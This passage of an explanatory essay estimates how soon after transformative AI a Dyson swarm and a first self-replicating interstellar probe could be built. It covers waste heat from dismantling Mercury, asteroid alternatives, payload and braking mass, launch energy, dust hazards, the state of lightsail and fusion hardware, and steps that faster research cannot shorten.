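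In the reconstructed run, the surface reaches 1,000 K in about year 28 if launching wastes a tenth of the lifting energy, and in about year 23 if everything except the lifting energy turns to heat on the ground. Until then, the loop works as Armstrong and Sandberg describe. After that, mining could continue only at a steady rate unless someone found another way to remove the heat.

Some critics argue that the plan breaks the laws of thermodynamics because it delivers more power to each square metre of Mercury than leaves each square metre of the Sun. This objection would rule out a plan that used only mirrors, which cannot focus sunlight to a greater intensity than it has at the Sun's surface. It doesn't apply to Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, because their collectors first convert the light into electricity or a similar form of useful energy and release the rest into space as heat. The energy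 can then be as concentrated as the receiving equipment can handle. But even if only the power for launching had to reach the ground, receivers would eventually have to take in more than a gigawatt per square metre, about the output of a large power station.

### Getting rid of the heat

Bradbury (1999), in *Planetary Dismantlement*, proposed putting the waste heat first into the planet, then into the departing material, and finally into radiators.

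The planet is a poor place to store heat because rock conducts it slowly. Based on thequantummilkman's figure for silicates, heat would soak only about 25 metres into the ground in ten years. Bradbury didn't mind melting the planet, since liquid rock would be easier to pump and separate into elements. But everything on the surface would then have to float on the molten rock or hang above it.

If launching wastes a tenth of the energy as heat, each kilogram launched produces about half a megajoule of waste heat, enough to warm a kilogram of rock by roughly 1,100 K. Cargo that left glowing hot could therefore carry away all the waste heat and cool in space, where it would have plenty of surface to radiate from. Bradbury suggested launching it in heat-resistant containers, or freezing the outside of each load just long enough to launch it.

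The cargo can carry away the launchers' waste heat only if the launchers waste little energy. If they wasted as much energy as they put into the cargo, each kilogram would have to carry away over five megajoules, enough to vaporise much of it. To pass heat to the cargo, the machinery would also have to run hotter than the cargo or use heat pumps, which take more power. Superconducting coils would make the most efficient launchers, but they have to stay very cold.

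Radiators are the most general way to shed the waste heat. Bradbury imagined them on top of tall stalks, with holes to let the power beams through and coolant circulating up from the ground. If a tenth of the lifting energy were wasted, the radiators at the end of the reconstructed run would need about 2,400 times Mercury's surface area to stay at 1,000 K. That is less than a thousandth of the area of the collectors working by then, so a civilisation that could make the collectors could also make the radiators. Pumping so much hot fluid off a planet while dismantling the ground underneath would be harder.

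Thequantummilkman proposes keeping most of the heat off the planet. A machine on the ground would throw material a few hundred metres up, where a heavy, cup-shaped satellite would catch it as it passed. The collision would waste about half the energy as heat, but that heat would end up in the satellite, which could cool off in space. Nobody has worked out how large the satellite would have to be to survive the impact, or how soon it could return for another load.

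Disassembly is still possible despite the heat limit, but the last stage needs a cooling system of planetary size that Armstrong and Sandberg's plan doesn't include. Their estimate of 31 years for all of Mercury therefore isn't the conservative one they intended.

A finished swarm would have a heat problem of its own. As *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) explains, energy that a civilisation collects from its star must eventually leave as waste heat, and cooler machinery needs more surface to radiate from. To get rid of the Sun's full output, a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit would have to run at about 120 °C. Holding it at 255 K, or −18 °C, would take a sphere more than twice as wide. (The paper's text pairs 255 K with the smaller sphere, which is too small for the Sun's whole output.)

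### Thinner collectors and smaller worlds

The easiest way to avoid the heat limit is to take less of the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated 3.92 kilograms per square metre by spreading half of Mercury's mass over the swarm's area, without asking how little a collector could weigh. They expected the reflecting film to be about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. An iron film that thin weighs eight grams per square metre, so the entire swarm would need about 0.2% of Mercury, again assuming that half the mined material is usable. Thequantummilkman points out that the energy needed to remove a small part of a planet is almost proportional to the mass removed. At 1,000 K, Mercury could then radiate away a tenth of the lifting energy as heat in four and a half years instead of 1,300. Supports, engines and transmitters would add weight. If they made the collectors ten times as heavy, the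 cooling would take 45 years.

Even lighter collectors might not need to orbit. Centauri Dreams' *Stability of Interstellar Big Dumb Objects* (2026) describes the engineer Colin McInnes's idea of a "Dyson bubble", made of large reflectors, called statites, that the pressure of sunlight holds in place against the Sun's gravity. Sunlight can hold up about 1.5 grams per square metre of perfect mirror at any distance from the Sun, so a complete bubble at Mercury's distance would have a mass of about 6 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, less than 3% of the asteroid belt's. Nobody has built a power collector nearly that light, since the limit includes the engine and transmitter as well as the mirror. But Sandberg has come to prefer thin foils of this kind, and thinks the largest asteroids would supply enough material so that Mercury would not need to be dismantled.

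Asteroids are also much easier to take apart. Lifting a kilogram off an asteroid 100 kilometres across takes about 5,000 times less energy than lifting it off Mercury. If a tenth of the energy needed to pull the whole asteroid apart became heat, its surface, at 1,000 K, could radiate that heat away in less than a day. Refining each kilogram would produce as much heat as it does anywhere else, but gravity is so weak there that robots could carry the rock to thousands of separate factories, each with its own radiators.

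The asteroid belt contains only about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, less than 1% of Mercury's mass. That is enough for a complete swarm only if the collectors are much thinner than those in the 2013 plan. Sunlight there is also about 50 times weaker than at Mercury. Bradbury thought using asteroids would take longer because of the weaker sunlight, since exponential growth benefits most from plentiful energy at the start. Builders could send material inward to stronger sunlight, but each load would take about a year to arrive. They could also begin on Mercury and move to the asteroids once the planet grew too hot, when they would already have a large fleet.

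### Four years, or 20 to 60

Jordan Stone, whose three stages of competition put the contest for the Sun before the race to the stars, reworked Armstrong and Sandberg's model. Stone tried using asteroids instead of Mercury, placing the swarm much closer to the Sun, accounting for refining, and changing the build time. Stone thinks Mercury is unlikely to be disassembled and expects a full swarm built from metallic or stony asteroids to take between 20 and 60 years.

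Stone hasn't published the model because it is unfinished and because Stone is unsure whether it would be safe to publish an argument that swarms are easier to build than people thought. So nobody else can check which assumption produces the lower limit of 20 years. Stone describes the range as a subjective opinion.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked why a swarm should take as long as 20 years. A colony of a million tonnes would have to double about 48 times to match Mercury's mass. If it doubled every month, it would finish in about four years, ignoring limits such as heat. Kokotajlo suggested that using cold, scattered asteroids might avoid the heat limit. He saw no danger in publishing the model.

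Stone agreed that five years per collector was extremely conservative once advanced AI was running the robots, and guessed that turning asteroid material into a collector might take days or weeks. Stone also called the five years "essentially the doubling time" of the 2013 model. In the reconstruction the doubling time is about eight and a half months, so growth in the model is already much faster than that description suggests. Stone thought a shortage of some rare material might slow production, perhaps something needed for computers or the argon that some spacecraft engines use as fuel.

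They disagree mostly about how fast the factories could double. The colony would need 48 doublings, which would take Kokotajlo's four years at one a month, but 48 years at one a year, towards the upper end of Stone's range. Nothing close to a million-tonne colony exists yet, and growing one from a 100-tonne seed would take another 13 doublings.

The energy needed to make new panels probably wouldn't rule out monthly doubling. According to Epoch AI, a solar power system on Earth built to Binder's minimal design, set out in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, could double within weeks, given abundant robot labour. Near Mercury the same panels would receive several times as much sunlight. But the design assumes decades of engineering progress, and it doesn't show that a complete industry in space, with its own mines and chip plants, could grow as fast.

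Another participant in the discussion doubted that anyone was close to starting. Most of the technology doesn't exist, and the groups working on its parts have little money and few connections with one another. Developing it quickly would take a joint research effort larger than the Apollo programme. AI might do most of that research, but Stone's and Kokotajlo's figures both start after the research is done.

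### How much of a swarm a first launch needs

A first launch to a nearby star needs only a tiny fraction of the full swarm that Armstrong and Sandberg planned for reaching other galaxies. In the reconstructed run, a billionth of the collectors are working after about 20 years. They supply 1.3 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than 6,000 times the world's present energy use. Two hours of that output could bring one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne fission probes to half the speed of light, if half of the energy reached the probe.

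Collecting so little energy wouldn't require taking a planet apart. Even at 3.92 kilograms per square metre, a billionth of the swarm would weigh about 165 billion tonnes. An asteroid six or seven kilometres across could supply that much material even if half of the asteroid were waste. Lifting the same mass off Mercury would produce negligible heat.

Launching the collectors might not be necessary. Thequantummilkman suggested covering Mercury's surface with panels. The blog estimates that they would catch 6.5 × 10¹⁵ watts of sunlight, but the planet intercepts 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, about 26 times as much. At one-third efficiency, panels on the ground would supply almost half as much power as a billionth of the swarm, without mass drivers or a five-year wait for collectors to reach their orbits. The power would still have to get from the ground to a launcher in space.

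Because the swarm grows exponentially, aiming for a much smaller one saves relatively little time. The reconstructed swarm reaches a millionth of its full size in year 27, a thousandth in year 34 and full size in year 41, so each thousandfold reduction saves only about seven years. Similarly, a heavier probe that needed 1,000 times the energy would have to wait about seven more years, or somewhat less if its builders stored up energy for months before launch. The count of years starts when the first square kilometre of panels is running on Mercury and mines, mass drivers and factories are ready to use its power.

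## Building and launching a probe that can stop and copy itself

The energy needed for a launch depends mostly on the mass of the payload, the part of the probe that must arrive working. Each kilogram of payload needs fuel to stop it at the destination, and the launcher must accelerate that fuel too. Published payload masses range from less than a millionth of a gram to 1,000 tonnes. At a given speed, the energy needed to launch one of the heaviest probes could launch about a million billion of the lightest.

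### From factories to seeds

Freitas's interstellar probe has the heaviest payload, at 1,000 tonnes. The seed factory makes up 443 tonnes, and most of the rest is maintenance robots, instruments, smaller probes and a beryllium shield. The seed would use large but familiar machines, such as furnaces, refineries and robots that make chips. Armstrong and Sandberg put the self-copying part at 500 tonnes and treat that as an upper limit, because Freitas's other assumptions were so cautious. However, a factory that had to make modern chips from the start might weigh more.

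Armstrong and Sandberg chose a replicator mass of 30 grams for their main model, reasoning from living things. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds an oak, which makes more acorns. DNA stores so much information per gram that the replicator's blueprints and AI software would add only a few grams. They pictured a replicator that lands on an asteroid, crawls like a centipede, spreads solar collectors and draws material out of the rock as roots do.

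An acorn, though, starts in soil, water and air, and it only builds an oak. The replicator would have to refine metals and make computers, and its mass would have to double about 22 times to match NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed. Nobody has designed such a replicator, so the 30-gram figure is a guess at what physics allows and doesn't predict when one could be built.

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) also lists a payload of 0.8 micrograms, slightly less than the mass of the smallest plant seeds. A machine that small would have to build almost molecule by molecule. The smallest replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg mention is a proposed molecular assembler with less than a hundredth of the mass of a bacterium, and they accept that there is no known engineering path to it.

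The first replicator built by AI-run industry might weigh less than the factory and more than the acorn, perhaps near the 12 to 41 tonnes that Metzger and colleagues propose landing on the Moon.

### Leaving the engine at home

A rocket has to accelerate the fuel it will burn later, so the fuel needed grows much faster than the speed. Project Daedalus, the British fusion rocket that Freitas adapted, is an extreme example. According to *Xenology*, it would have weighed 54,000 tonnes at launch, 50,000 of them fuel, and would have flown past its target at 12% of light speed because it would have had no fuel left to stop.

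Freitas doubled the size of the Daedalus design and used all its fuel for stopping. The resulting craft would weigh 107,000 tonnes and carry a 1,000-tonne payload. Getting it up to speed would take a booster about 100 times heavier, bringing the whole probe to 10.7 million tonnes. The engines would burn for four years at each end of a 43-year coast. Freitas noted that nobody had done a design study for a starship of that size, so its feasibility was unknown.

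A fixed launcher, which stays behind and accelerates the probe, makes the booster unnecessary. One candidate is a coilgun, a line of electromagnets that switch on and off in turn to pull the probe along. Armstrong and Sandberg cite work putting the theoretical efficiency of superconducting coilguns near 100%, and they assume 50%. They mention the long barrels but don't say how long. At a steady acceleration, the physics gives

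barrel length = (γ − 1)c² / acceleration

where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 10,000 times Earth's gravity, the barrel would be 4.6 million kilometres long for a speed of 0.1c, or 12 times the distance to the Moon. For 0.5c it would be 142 million kilometres, almost the distance from Earth to the Sun. The barrel could be a string of separate coils floating in space, but each would have to switch extremely fast, since a probe at 0.5c passes a one-metre coil in seven nanoseconds. A factory with furnaces and robot arms might stand 100 gravities at best, and then even the 0.1c barrel would stretch three times as far as the Sun.

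A laser can launch a probe without a barrel, because light carries momentum and a strong beam pushes a reflective sail. *Propellantless space exploration* (2025) traces the idea to Robert Forward in 1962. But light bouncing off a slow mirror keeps most of its energy. Even with a perfect mirror, only about 10% of the beam's energy ends up in a probe accelerated to 0.1c, and 42% at 0.5c. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 50% is therefore too high for a laser at these speeds, even before counting losses in the laser itself. *The Hidden Physics Complicating Interstellar Lightsails* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports a new calculation by Chao Shen and Jiaze Li in which light also exerts a drag on a sail moving at a large fraction of light speed.

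A probe launched by coilgun or laser can't send its own copies onward until it has built another coilgun or laser at its destination, along with the power supply to run it. Freitas's rocket needed no launcher, but its factory had to extract ten million tonnes of fuel from a giant planet's atmosphere for each copy.

### Stopping at the other end

The first probe to reach a star finds no launcher there to catch it. Sandberg gives the least it can weigh if it brakes by rocket:

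launched mass = payload × exp(artanh(v/c) / (exhaust speed/c))

The function artanh(v/c) is nearly equal to v/c at low speeds and grows without limit as the probe nears the speed of light. For a fusion rocket, Sandberg uses an exhaust speed of 0.119c. Stopping from 0.1c gives an exponent of 0.1003/0.119, or 0.84, so the probe must weigh 2.3 times as much as its payload. Stopping from 0.5c gives an exponent of 4.6, and the probe must weigh 101 times as much. A 500-tonne payload therefore needs a probe of about 1,160 tonnes if launched at 0.1c, or about 50,000 tonnes at 0.5c.

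Sandberg doesn't explain the 0.119c, but it matches the exhaust speed a rocket would reach if it fused all its hydrogen into helium and all the energy went into the exhaust. The Sun takes billions of years to burn hydrogen that way. Armstrong and Sandberg's earlier figure of 0.0843c came from deuterium and tritium, the fuels most fusion researchers use, with 5% of the rocket's mass set aside for hardware. Freitas's probe would have a much slower exhaust than either. It needs 107,000 tonnes to stop 1,000 tonnes from 12% of light speed, which by the formula corresponds to an exhaust speed of about 0.026c.

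| Exhaust speed | Basis | Launched mass at 0.1c | Launched mass at 0.5c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.119c | Sandberg's fusion rocket | 1,160 tonnes | 50,000 tonnes |
| 0.084c | Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket | 1,640 tonnes | 340,000 tonnes |
| 0.04c | Sandberg's fission rocket | 6,100 tonnes | 460 million tonnes |
| 0.026c | Implied by Freitas's design | 24,000 tonnes | 900 billion tonnes |

All four rows are for a 500-tonne payload. A poor engine makes the probe about 20 times heavier at 0.1c, which a large industry could probably handle, but it rules the mission out at 0.5c. Anyone launching a heavy probe with an untried engine would therefore have a strong reason to fly slowly.

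The formula also counts everything except the payload as fuel, which is a problem for very small probes. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the probe feeds its own engine into the exhaust as it slows, until only the 30-gram payload remains. But even in ideal conditions, a chain reaction needs roughly 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235. When one of their fission probes had shrunk to a kilogram, it would still be moving at about 14% of light speed and could no longer run a uranium reactor. Fusion has no such sharp limit, but nobody has made a fusion device that weighs grams.

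A probe could also brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, a large superconducting loop whose magnetic field pushes against the thin gas between the stars. Armstrong and Sandberg left it out to keep their plan conservative. With Sandberg's figure for the density of the gas, slowing 500 tonnes from 0.1c to 0.01c within one light year would take a field about 400 kilometres across, if the field stopped all the gas it met and kept its width throughout. The braking would last almost 40 years. A fusion rocket could then stop the probe with about 44 tonnes of fuel. The same field would save far more fuel at 0.5c, replacing nearly all the 50,000 tonnes, provided that the loop were light enough.

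### Energy for one probe

A probe's kinetic energy per kilogram is (γ − 1)c², or 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules at 0.1c and 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules at 0.5c. Multiplying this by the launched mass gives the total energy required by a perfectly efficient launcher. The table uses fusion braking at 0.119c.

| Payload | Speed | Launched mass | Launch energy | Time at present world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tonnes | 0.1c | 1,160 tonnes | 5 × 10²⁰ J | 10 months |
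| 500 tonnes | 0.5c | 50,000 tonnes | 7 × 10²³ J | 1,100 years |
| 30 grams | 0.1c | 70 grams | 3 × 10¹³ J | 1.6 seconds |
| 30 grams | 0.5c | 3 kilograms | 4 × 10¹⁶ J | 35 minutes |

Launching the probe at 0.5c instead of 0.1c takes over 1,300 times the energy, because the probe needs more fuel and each kilogram needs more energy. Even so, collecting that energy looks manageable for an industry in space. If the launcher wasted half the energy, a billionth of a Dyson swarm could supply the 500-tonne probe in a little over two hours for 0.1c, or about four months for 0.5c. Launching a 40-tonne payload at 0.1c would take as much energy as the world now uses in 24 days.

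Delivering the energy is harder than collecting it. A coilgun at 10,000 gravities brings a probe to 0.1c in five minutes. For the 1,160-tonne probe, the coils would have to release about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ watts, ten times all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the launcher would need enormous energy stores along its length. The 70-gram probe would need about 100 gigawatts. A laser can deliver the energy more slowly, but it must then keep its beam on the probe for longer. A perfect 100-gigawatt laser would take 55 minutes to push 70 grams to 0.1c, ignoring the sail's mass. The same laser would take more than 1,700 years to bring the 1,160-tonne probe to that speed.

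### Gas, dust and spare probes

Interstellar space is nearly empty, but a fast probe travels through a lot of it. At the densities given in *Space races*, each square metre of the probe's front would hit about 40 milligrams of gas and a quarter of a milligram of dust on the way to Proxima Centauri.

The interstellar gas hits the probe as a steady beam of protons, delivering about 14 watts per square metre at 0.1c and 2,400 at 0.5c. The higher figure is nearly twice the strength of sunlight at Earth and would hold a one-metre cube near room temperature. Sandberg calculates that such a cube would reach the melting point of iron only above 99% of light speed, and that a long thin probe could go faster still.

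Radiation damage sets in sooner. A proton striking at 0.1c stops within a fraction of a millimetre, but one at 0.5c can pass through about 15 centimetres of water. Shielding one square centimetre against the faster proton takes about 15 grams, half the weight of the small replicator. Fuel could shield the probe during the coast, but the probe burns that fuel before it arrives.

Dust is less predictable. A typical grain, at around 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, is far too small to matter, but rare large grains are dangerous. Sandberg takes 2.5 micrograms, a grain about a tenth of a millimetre wide, as a plausible hazard. It would hit with the energy of a quarter of a kilogram of TNT at 0.1c, and eight kilograms at 0.5c. Breaking every chemical bond in a 30-gram diamond takes about as much energy as half a kilogram of TNT releases.

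If an impact destroys a probe, the builders can send spares. Let A be the area of the front, d the distance and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. The number of probes to launch for each one expected to arrive is

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

Nobody knows ρ well. Standard models include almost no grains larger than a hundredth of a millimetre, but Sandberg cites newer results that suggest there are more. If 1% of the dust's mass were in 2.5-microgram grains, each square metre of a probe's front would hit one, on average, on the way to Proxima. An unshielded probe with a ten-square-metre front would then need about 22,000 launches for one expected arrival, while one with a one-square-centimetre front would need hardly any spares. Sending spares therefore works well when the risk is small but quickly becomes impractical as the risk grows, so a wide probe needs armour or some way of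 clearing the dust ahead of it.

For galaxies at the edge of reach, Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe that has a frontal area of one square centimetre and can survive a grenade blast. Their formula gives 31 probes per galaxy at 99% of light speed, which they raise to 40 "in order to guarantee that one arrives". Forty probes don't guarantee an arrival, because if each has one chance in 31 of surviving, at least one arrives only about 73% of the time. A 99% chance would take about 140. At 0.5c and 0.8c they calculate that fewer than two are enough, so they send two. They use the same numbers for 500-tonne payloads, a choice they admit is arbitrary. These numbers don't allow for probes that fail for other reasons, such as an engine that won't start after decades in the cold.

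### Six hours of sunlight

The claim in the title *Eternity in six hours* is a short sum built on these parts. Armstrong and Sandberg take a 30-gram replicator with a fusion brake and launch it at 0.8c. With their exhaust speed of 0.0843c, the probe weighs nearly 14 tonnes, which they round up to 15. The universe is expanding, so at that speed probes can reach only about 762 million of its bright galaxies, and two for each makes 1.52 billion probes. Each one needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules. A Dyson swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and the launchers waste half of that, which gives

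(1.52 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10²⁰) / (3.8 × 10²⁶ × 1/3 × 1/2) = 21,600 seconds

or six hours. This was the slowest of their four cases. Fission-braked probes at 0.5c would take half an hour and reach 116 million galaxies. Antimatter-braked probes at 0.99c would take two hours and 20 minutes and reach 4.1 billion. Probes sent so far that the expansion of the universe slowed them down, with no braking rocket at all, would take 24 minutes.

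The six-hour estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. With the exhaust speed that Sandberg used five years later, the fusion probe would weigh about 300 kilograms and the time would fall to seven minutes. With 500-tonne replicators, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate 11,400 years.

The six-hour figure also measures the energy needed, not the time the launches would take. The probes would weigh 23 billion tonnes in total, and launching them all in six hours would mean 70,000 launches a second. While coasting, each would have to fit behind a front of one square centimetre. At that width, 15 tonnes of frozen fusion fuel would form a needle about 600 kilometres long. A sturdier probe with a wider front might work as well, since 15 tonnes of material ought to survive a blast stronger than a grenade's, but Armstrong and Sandberg didn't calculate that case. They also warn that dust inside our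 galaxy may make launching directly from the Sun unfeasible. The probes would then leave from staging points a few kiloparsecs, or roughly 10,000 light years, away from the galaxy.

An early launch to a nearby star needs none of this, so the energy for one probe is the more useful number. Even with a payload lighter than a letter, a fusion-braked probe at 0.8c would use as much energy as the world uses in 17 months.

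### What engineers have built

Lasers and sails are furthest along, mainly because of Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016 with a pledge of $100 million. The plan is to combine about 100 million small lasers on the ground into one 100-gigawatt beam. The beam would accelerate a sail about four metres wide, carrying a tiny chip, to 20% of light speed in ten minutes. The craft would fly past Alpha Centauri some 20 years later, with no way to stop or copy itself.

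Milner's project is now on hold. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that the project spent far less than $100 million, and that the group of Philip Lubin, whose ideas shaped the plan, received under $200,000 over eight years. James Benford, who worked on Starshot, disputes that it failed. His *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026) argues that the first phase only had to look for problems that would rule the idea out, and that it did so before the project paused in 2024.

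*Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Benford, 2026) describes most of the solutions as concepts that still need experiments. It puts the size and power of the laser array about 100,000 times beyond what anyone can build now. Laser prices would also have to fall 100- to 1,000-fold for the system to cost around $10 billion. Researchers have so far combined tens of lasers in the laboratory. Transformative AI and automated factories would help most with the price, since the array consists of millions of identical parts and its 100 gigawatts is only half a per cent of world energy use. Keeping the beams in step is a separate problem. Air turbulence would force an array on the ground to make millions of corrections a second, which is a good reason to put it in space.

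Sails are still very small. *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a patterned reflector 60 millimetres square and 200 nanometres thick. Starshot's sail would need about 3,500 times that area. In 2019 Zachary Manchester, an engineer who worked with Starshot, put 105 postage-stamp-sized satellites into orbit and showed that they could communicate with one another. Students at Cornell University have since flown free light sails in orbit (Williams, 2026, *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*).

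*High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (Norder, Keşkekler and Norte, 2026) describes the most informative test so far, carried out at Delft University of Technology. The researchers hung a two-millimetre square of silicon nitride, perforated with millions of tiny holes, from thin tethers and shone a 210-watt laser on it. The light pushed the square 1.75 micrometres within about 50 microseconds, about 10,000 times further than in earlier tests on reflectors of this kind. Within milliseconds, however, heat began to bend the square more strongly than the light pushed it. The team's simulations suggest that buckling starts when the centre is only about 8 °C warmer than the edges. The beam had 3% of the intensity Starshot needs, and the surrounding air helped cool the square, so Norder and colleagues expect worse buckling in space.

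A replicator's sail would have to carry much more than a chip. Benford cites a rule that in the cheapest laser system for a given job, speed falls with the fourth root of mass. If a probe of about one gram travels at 20% of light speed, a 30-gram replicator with fuel to brake would leave at about 7% of light speed and reach Proxima in around 60 years, if a brake that light existed.

Rocket brakes are much further off. In 2026 the British company Pulsar Fusion passed plasma through the exhaust channel of its planned fusion engine. The plasma was krypton, which isn't a fusion fuel, and the company has yet to measure thrust or exhaust speed, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pulsar Fusion reaches first plasma milestone in Sunbird fusion propulsion system*. Live Science's *Everything we know about space travel is going to change* reports that Pulsar hopes to fly a demonstration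 in 2027. A rival, Helicity Space, has a NASA grant for an early feasibility study. Even on the ground, the fusion company Helion doesn't expect to supply its first electricity to the grid until 2028, its chief executive told Fortune (2026).

Pulsar's engine wouldn't stop an interstellar probe even if it met its targets. Particle News' *Pulsar Fusion reaches first plasma in Sunbird fusion rocket test* reports performance figures, attributed to the company, that imply an exhaust speed of 100 to 150 kilometres per second, or about 0.03 to 0.05% of light speed. That would be excellent for a trip to Mars, but Sandberg's figure for exhaust speed is at least 240 times higher. Braking 500 tonnes from 0.1c with Pulsar's exhaust would take more fuel than there is matter in the visible universe.

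Magnetic sails avoid the need for such an engine. In *Interstellar Travel IV*, Williams (2026) includes them among the sail methods he considers the most plausible way to reach another star within a lifetime, but nobody has braked a spacecraft with one. The nearest hardware is a shoebox-sized thruster with superconducting magnets that pushes against Earth's magnetic field. It completed its first tests in orbit this year (Pultarova, 2026, *Acceleration without fuel*). Earth's field in low orbit, where most satellites fly, is thousands of times stronger than the field between the stars. A magnetic sail would instead have to push against thin interstellar gas, using a loop many kilometres wide that stayed superconducting for decades.

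## How long after transformative AI the first launch could come

The delay is the time from transformative AI to the first launch of a self-replicating interstellar probe. Epoch AI's method for such estimates is to define the machine, state what the AI can do, and work out how long that AI would need. For the probe, the delay consists of growth time and serial time. Growth time is how long industry takes to become large enough, and it is proportional to the doubling time. Serial time is spent on steps that must happen one after another, such as inventing a payload, flying it to a test site and waiting to see whether it works, and more factories would hardly shorten it.

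### Growth time for three launches

Sending a 500-tonne payload at 10% of light speed, with a good fusion brake, takes about ten months of present world energy use, so today's supply would be enough if all of it could be diverted to the launch. At half the speed of light, the same payload needs about 1,100 years of present use, so world energy output would have to double ten times to supply it in a single year. Output would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's.

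| Target | Doublings of world energy use | Every 3 years | Every year | Every month | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tonnes at 0.1c | 0 | None | None | None | None |
| 500 tonnes at 0.5c | 10 | 30 years | 10 years | 10 months | 5.4 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 132 years | 44 years | 3.7 years | 8.3 years |

The three fixed rates roughly match the current growth rate of robot production, the common estimate for fully automated industry, and Shulman's estimate assuming much cheaper solar panels. In the last column, the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, with a minimum of one month.

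Real launches would need more growth than this. Nobody is likely to give a launch all the world's energy, and giving it 1% would add nearly seven doublings for either probe. Launchers also waste energy. A laser that brought the slow probe up to speed within a year would use more than eight times as much energy as the world does now, which adds three doublings. The first doubling would also take longer than later ones, as it does in Binder's model.

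Ten doublings is also about as far as energy use could grow on Earth. In the introduction to its interview with Shulman, 80,000 Hours names waste heat as the physical limit that would be hardest to engineer around. An economy that used 1,000 times as much energy as today's, from fusion or some other fuel, would release about a sixth as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun and warm the planet by more than 10 °C. Most of the later doublings would have to happen in space.

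Industry in space starts from almost nothing, though, and a launcher is a very large machine. To push the slow probe for a year, a laser array would have to produce about 170 trillion watts of light. Even if the lasers and their solar panels together weighed only one kilogram per kilowatt, the array would weigh 170 million tonnes, which is 21 doublings from NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed. One kilogram per kilowatt is optimistic, since the solar panels alone on today's spacecraft weigh roughly ten times as much per kilowatt. A coilgun would be much heavier because of its energy stores. If it used batteries like today's, which hold about a megajoule per kilogram, they would weigh some 500 billion tonnes, or 32 doublings from the same seed.

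The slow probe needs no growth in energy but a lot of growth in space industry. The 21 doublings needed for the laser would take 63 years at one doubling every three years, 21 years at one a year, and 21 months at one a month. With accelerating growth, they would take a little over six years.

Untested technology may well delay a first launch more than a shortage of energy. If the payload were as light as Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator, a shortage of energy would cause almost no delay, and nearly all of the remaining time would go to inventing a machine that nobody knows how to design.

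### Steps that more factories can't shorten

Before industry can grow in space, somebody has to invent a seed factory that works there. Freitas's interstellar design is 46 years old, and nobody has built even a lunar version. Other ideas in spaceflight took decades too. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before the first rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years ahead with communications satellites. Epoch AI chose these cases because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often such ideas fail. Much of the delay was also spent waiting for money, interest and better materials, and AI might shorten that wait.

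The seed then has to travel to its site. The Moon is only three days away, which is a good reason to start there. A low-energy flight to Mercury takes three and a half months, but stopping there is hard. NASA's MESSENGER spacecraft spent more than six years flying past planets to slow down enough to enter orbit. The middle of the asteroid belt is about 15 months away. Stronger engines would shorten these trips, but if the first seed failed on arrival, its replacement would have to make the same trip. NASA's lunar design also allowed a year for setting up the site.

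Testing replication takes at least as long as replication itself. Copying errors might appear only after several generations, so a careful builder would want to observe that many. Ten generations take ten years if each takes a year, but ten months if each takes a month, so this is one part of the testing that faster machines do shorten.

Brakes are harder to test. At 10% of light speed, a craft covers the distance from the Sun to Neptune in under two days. After Freitas's four-year braking burn, the probe would stop about a quarter of a light year from home, and its signal would take three months to return. A full trial of a magnetic sail would take decades. A full rehearsal, with a probe reaching Proxima Centauri and reporting back, would take more than 46 years. An early launch would therefore have to rely on shorter tests of separate parts.

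The launcher also needs trials. A laser that pushed the slow probe for a year would have to keep its beam on the sail until the probe was a twentieth of a light year away. With infrared light, that would take a laser array and a sail each about 35 kilometres wide. Builders could practise on small craft, but a sail of that size might wrinkle or tear in ways a small one doesn't.

Whoever launches the probe might also want time to make sure they can trust the AI on board, since nobody could correct it quickly once it had left. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo says it would probably take more than a year to work out how to build a mind that is smarter than people and shares their values, and he isn't sure that a decade would be enough. Somebody in a hurry could skip this step, as they could any other test.

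### How much AI could compress the research

Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) describes a self-replicating probe as far beyond present capability and notes that our machines, unlike the simplest bacterium, cannot grow. A commenter told Stone that work on Dyson swarm technology was scattered and poorly funded. He compared the step from today's papers on space mining to a self-replicating factory in deep space with the step from a medieval blacksmith to a gigafactory.

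Transformative AI would address the scattering and the lack of funds fairly directly, because the same AI systems could work on mining, chips, lasers and brakes at once without separate grants or careers. The missing technologies are a bigger problem, and how long they would take depends on how much faster research becomes. Barlow's 2012 estimate was a few hundred years, taken here as 300. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill discussed the possibility of a century of progress in a decade, which would shorten 300 years to 30. In another 80,000 Hours interview, Ajeya Cotra saw a pretty good chance that by 2050 the world will have changed as much as it has since people were hunter-gatherers. She likened this to 10,000 years of progress in 25 years, a rate that would shorten 300 years to nine months.

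Averages like these obscure the steps that AI can't speed up. Suppose a programme consists of 25 years of design work and five years of flights and endurance tests. If AI does the design work 100 times faster, the programme takes five years and three months. Making the AI ten times faster again saves less than three months. AI could perhaps cut the five years of testing to two by simulating designs first and running many tests in parallel, but it can't reduce the time a test flight needs to complete its orbit.

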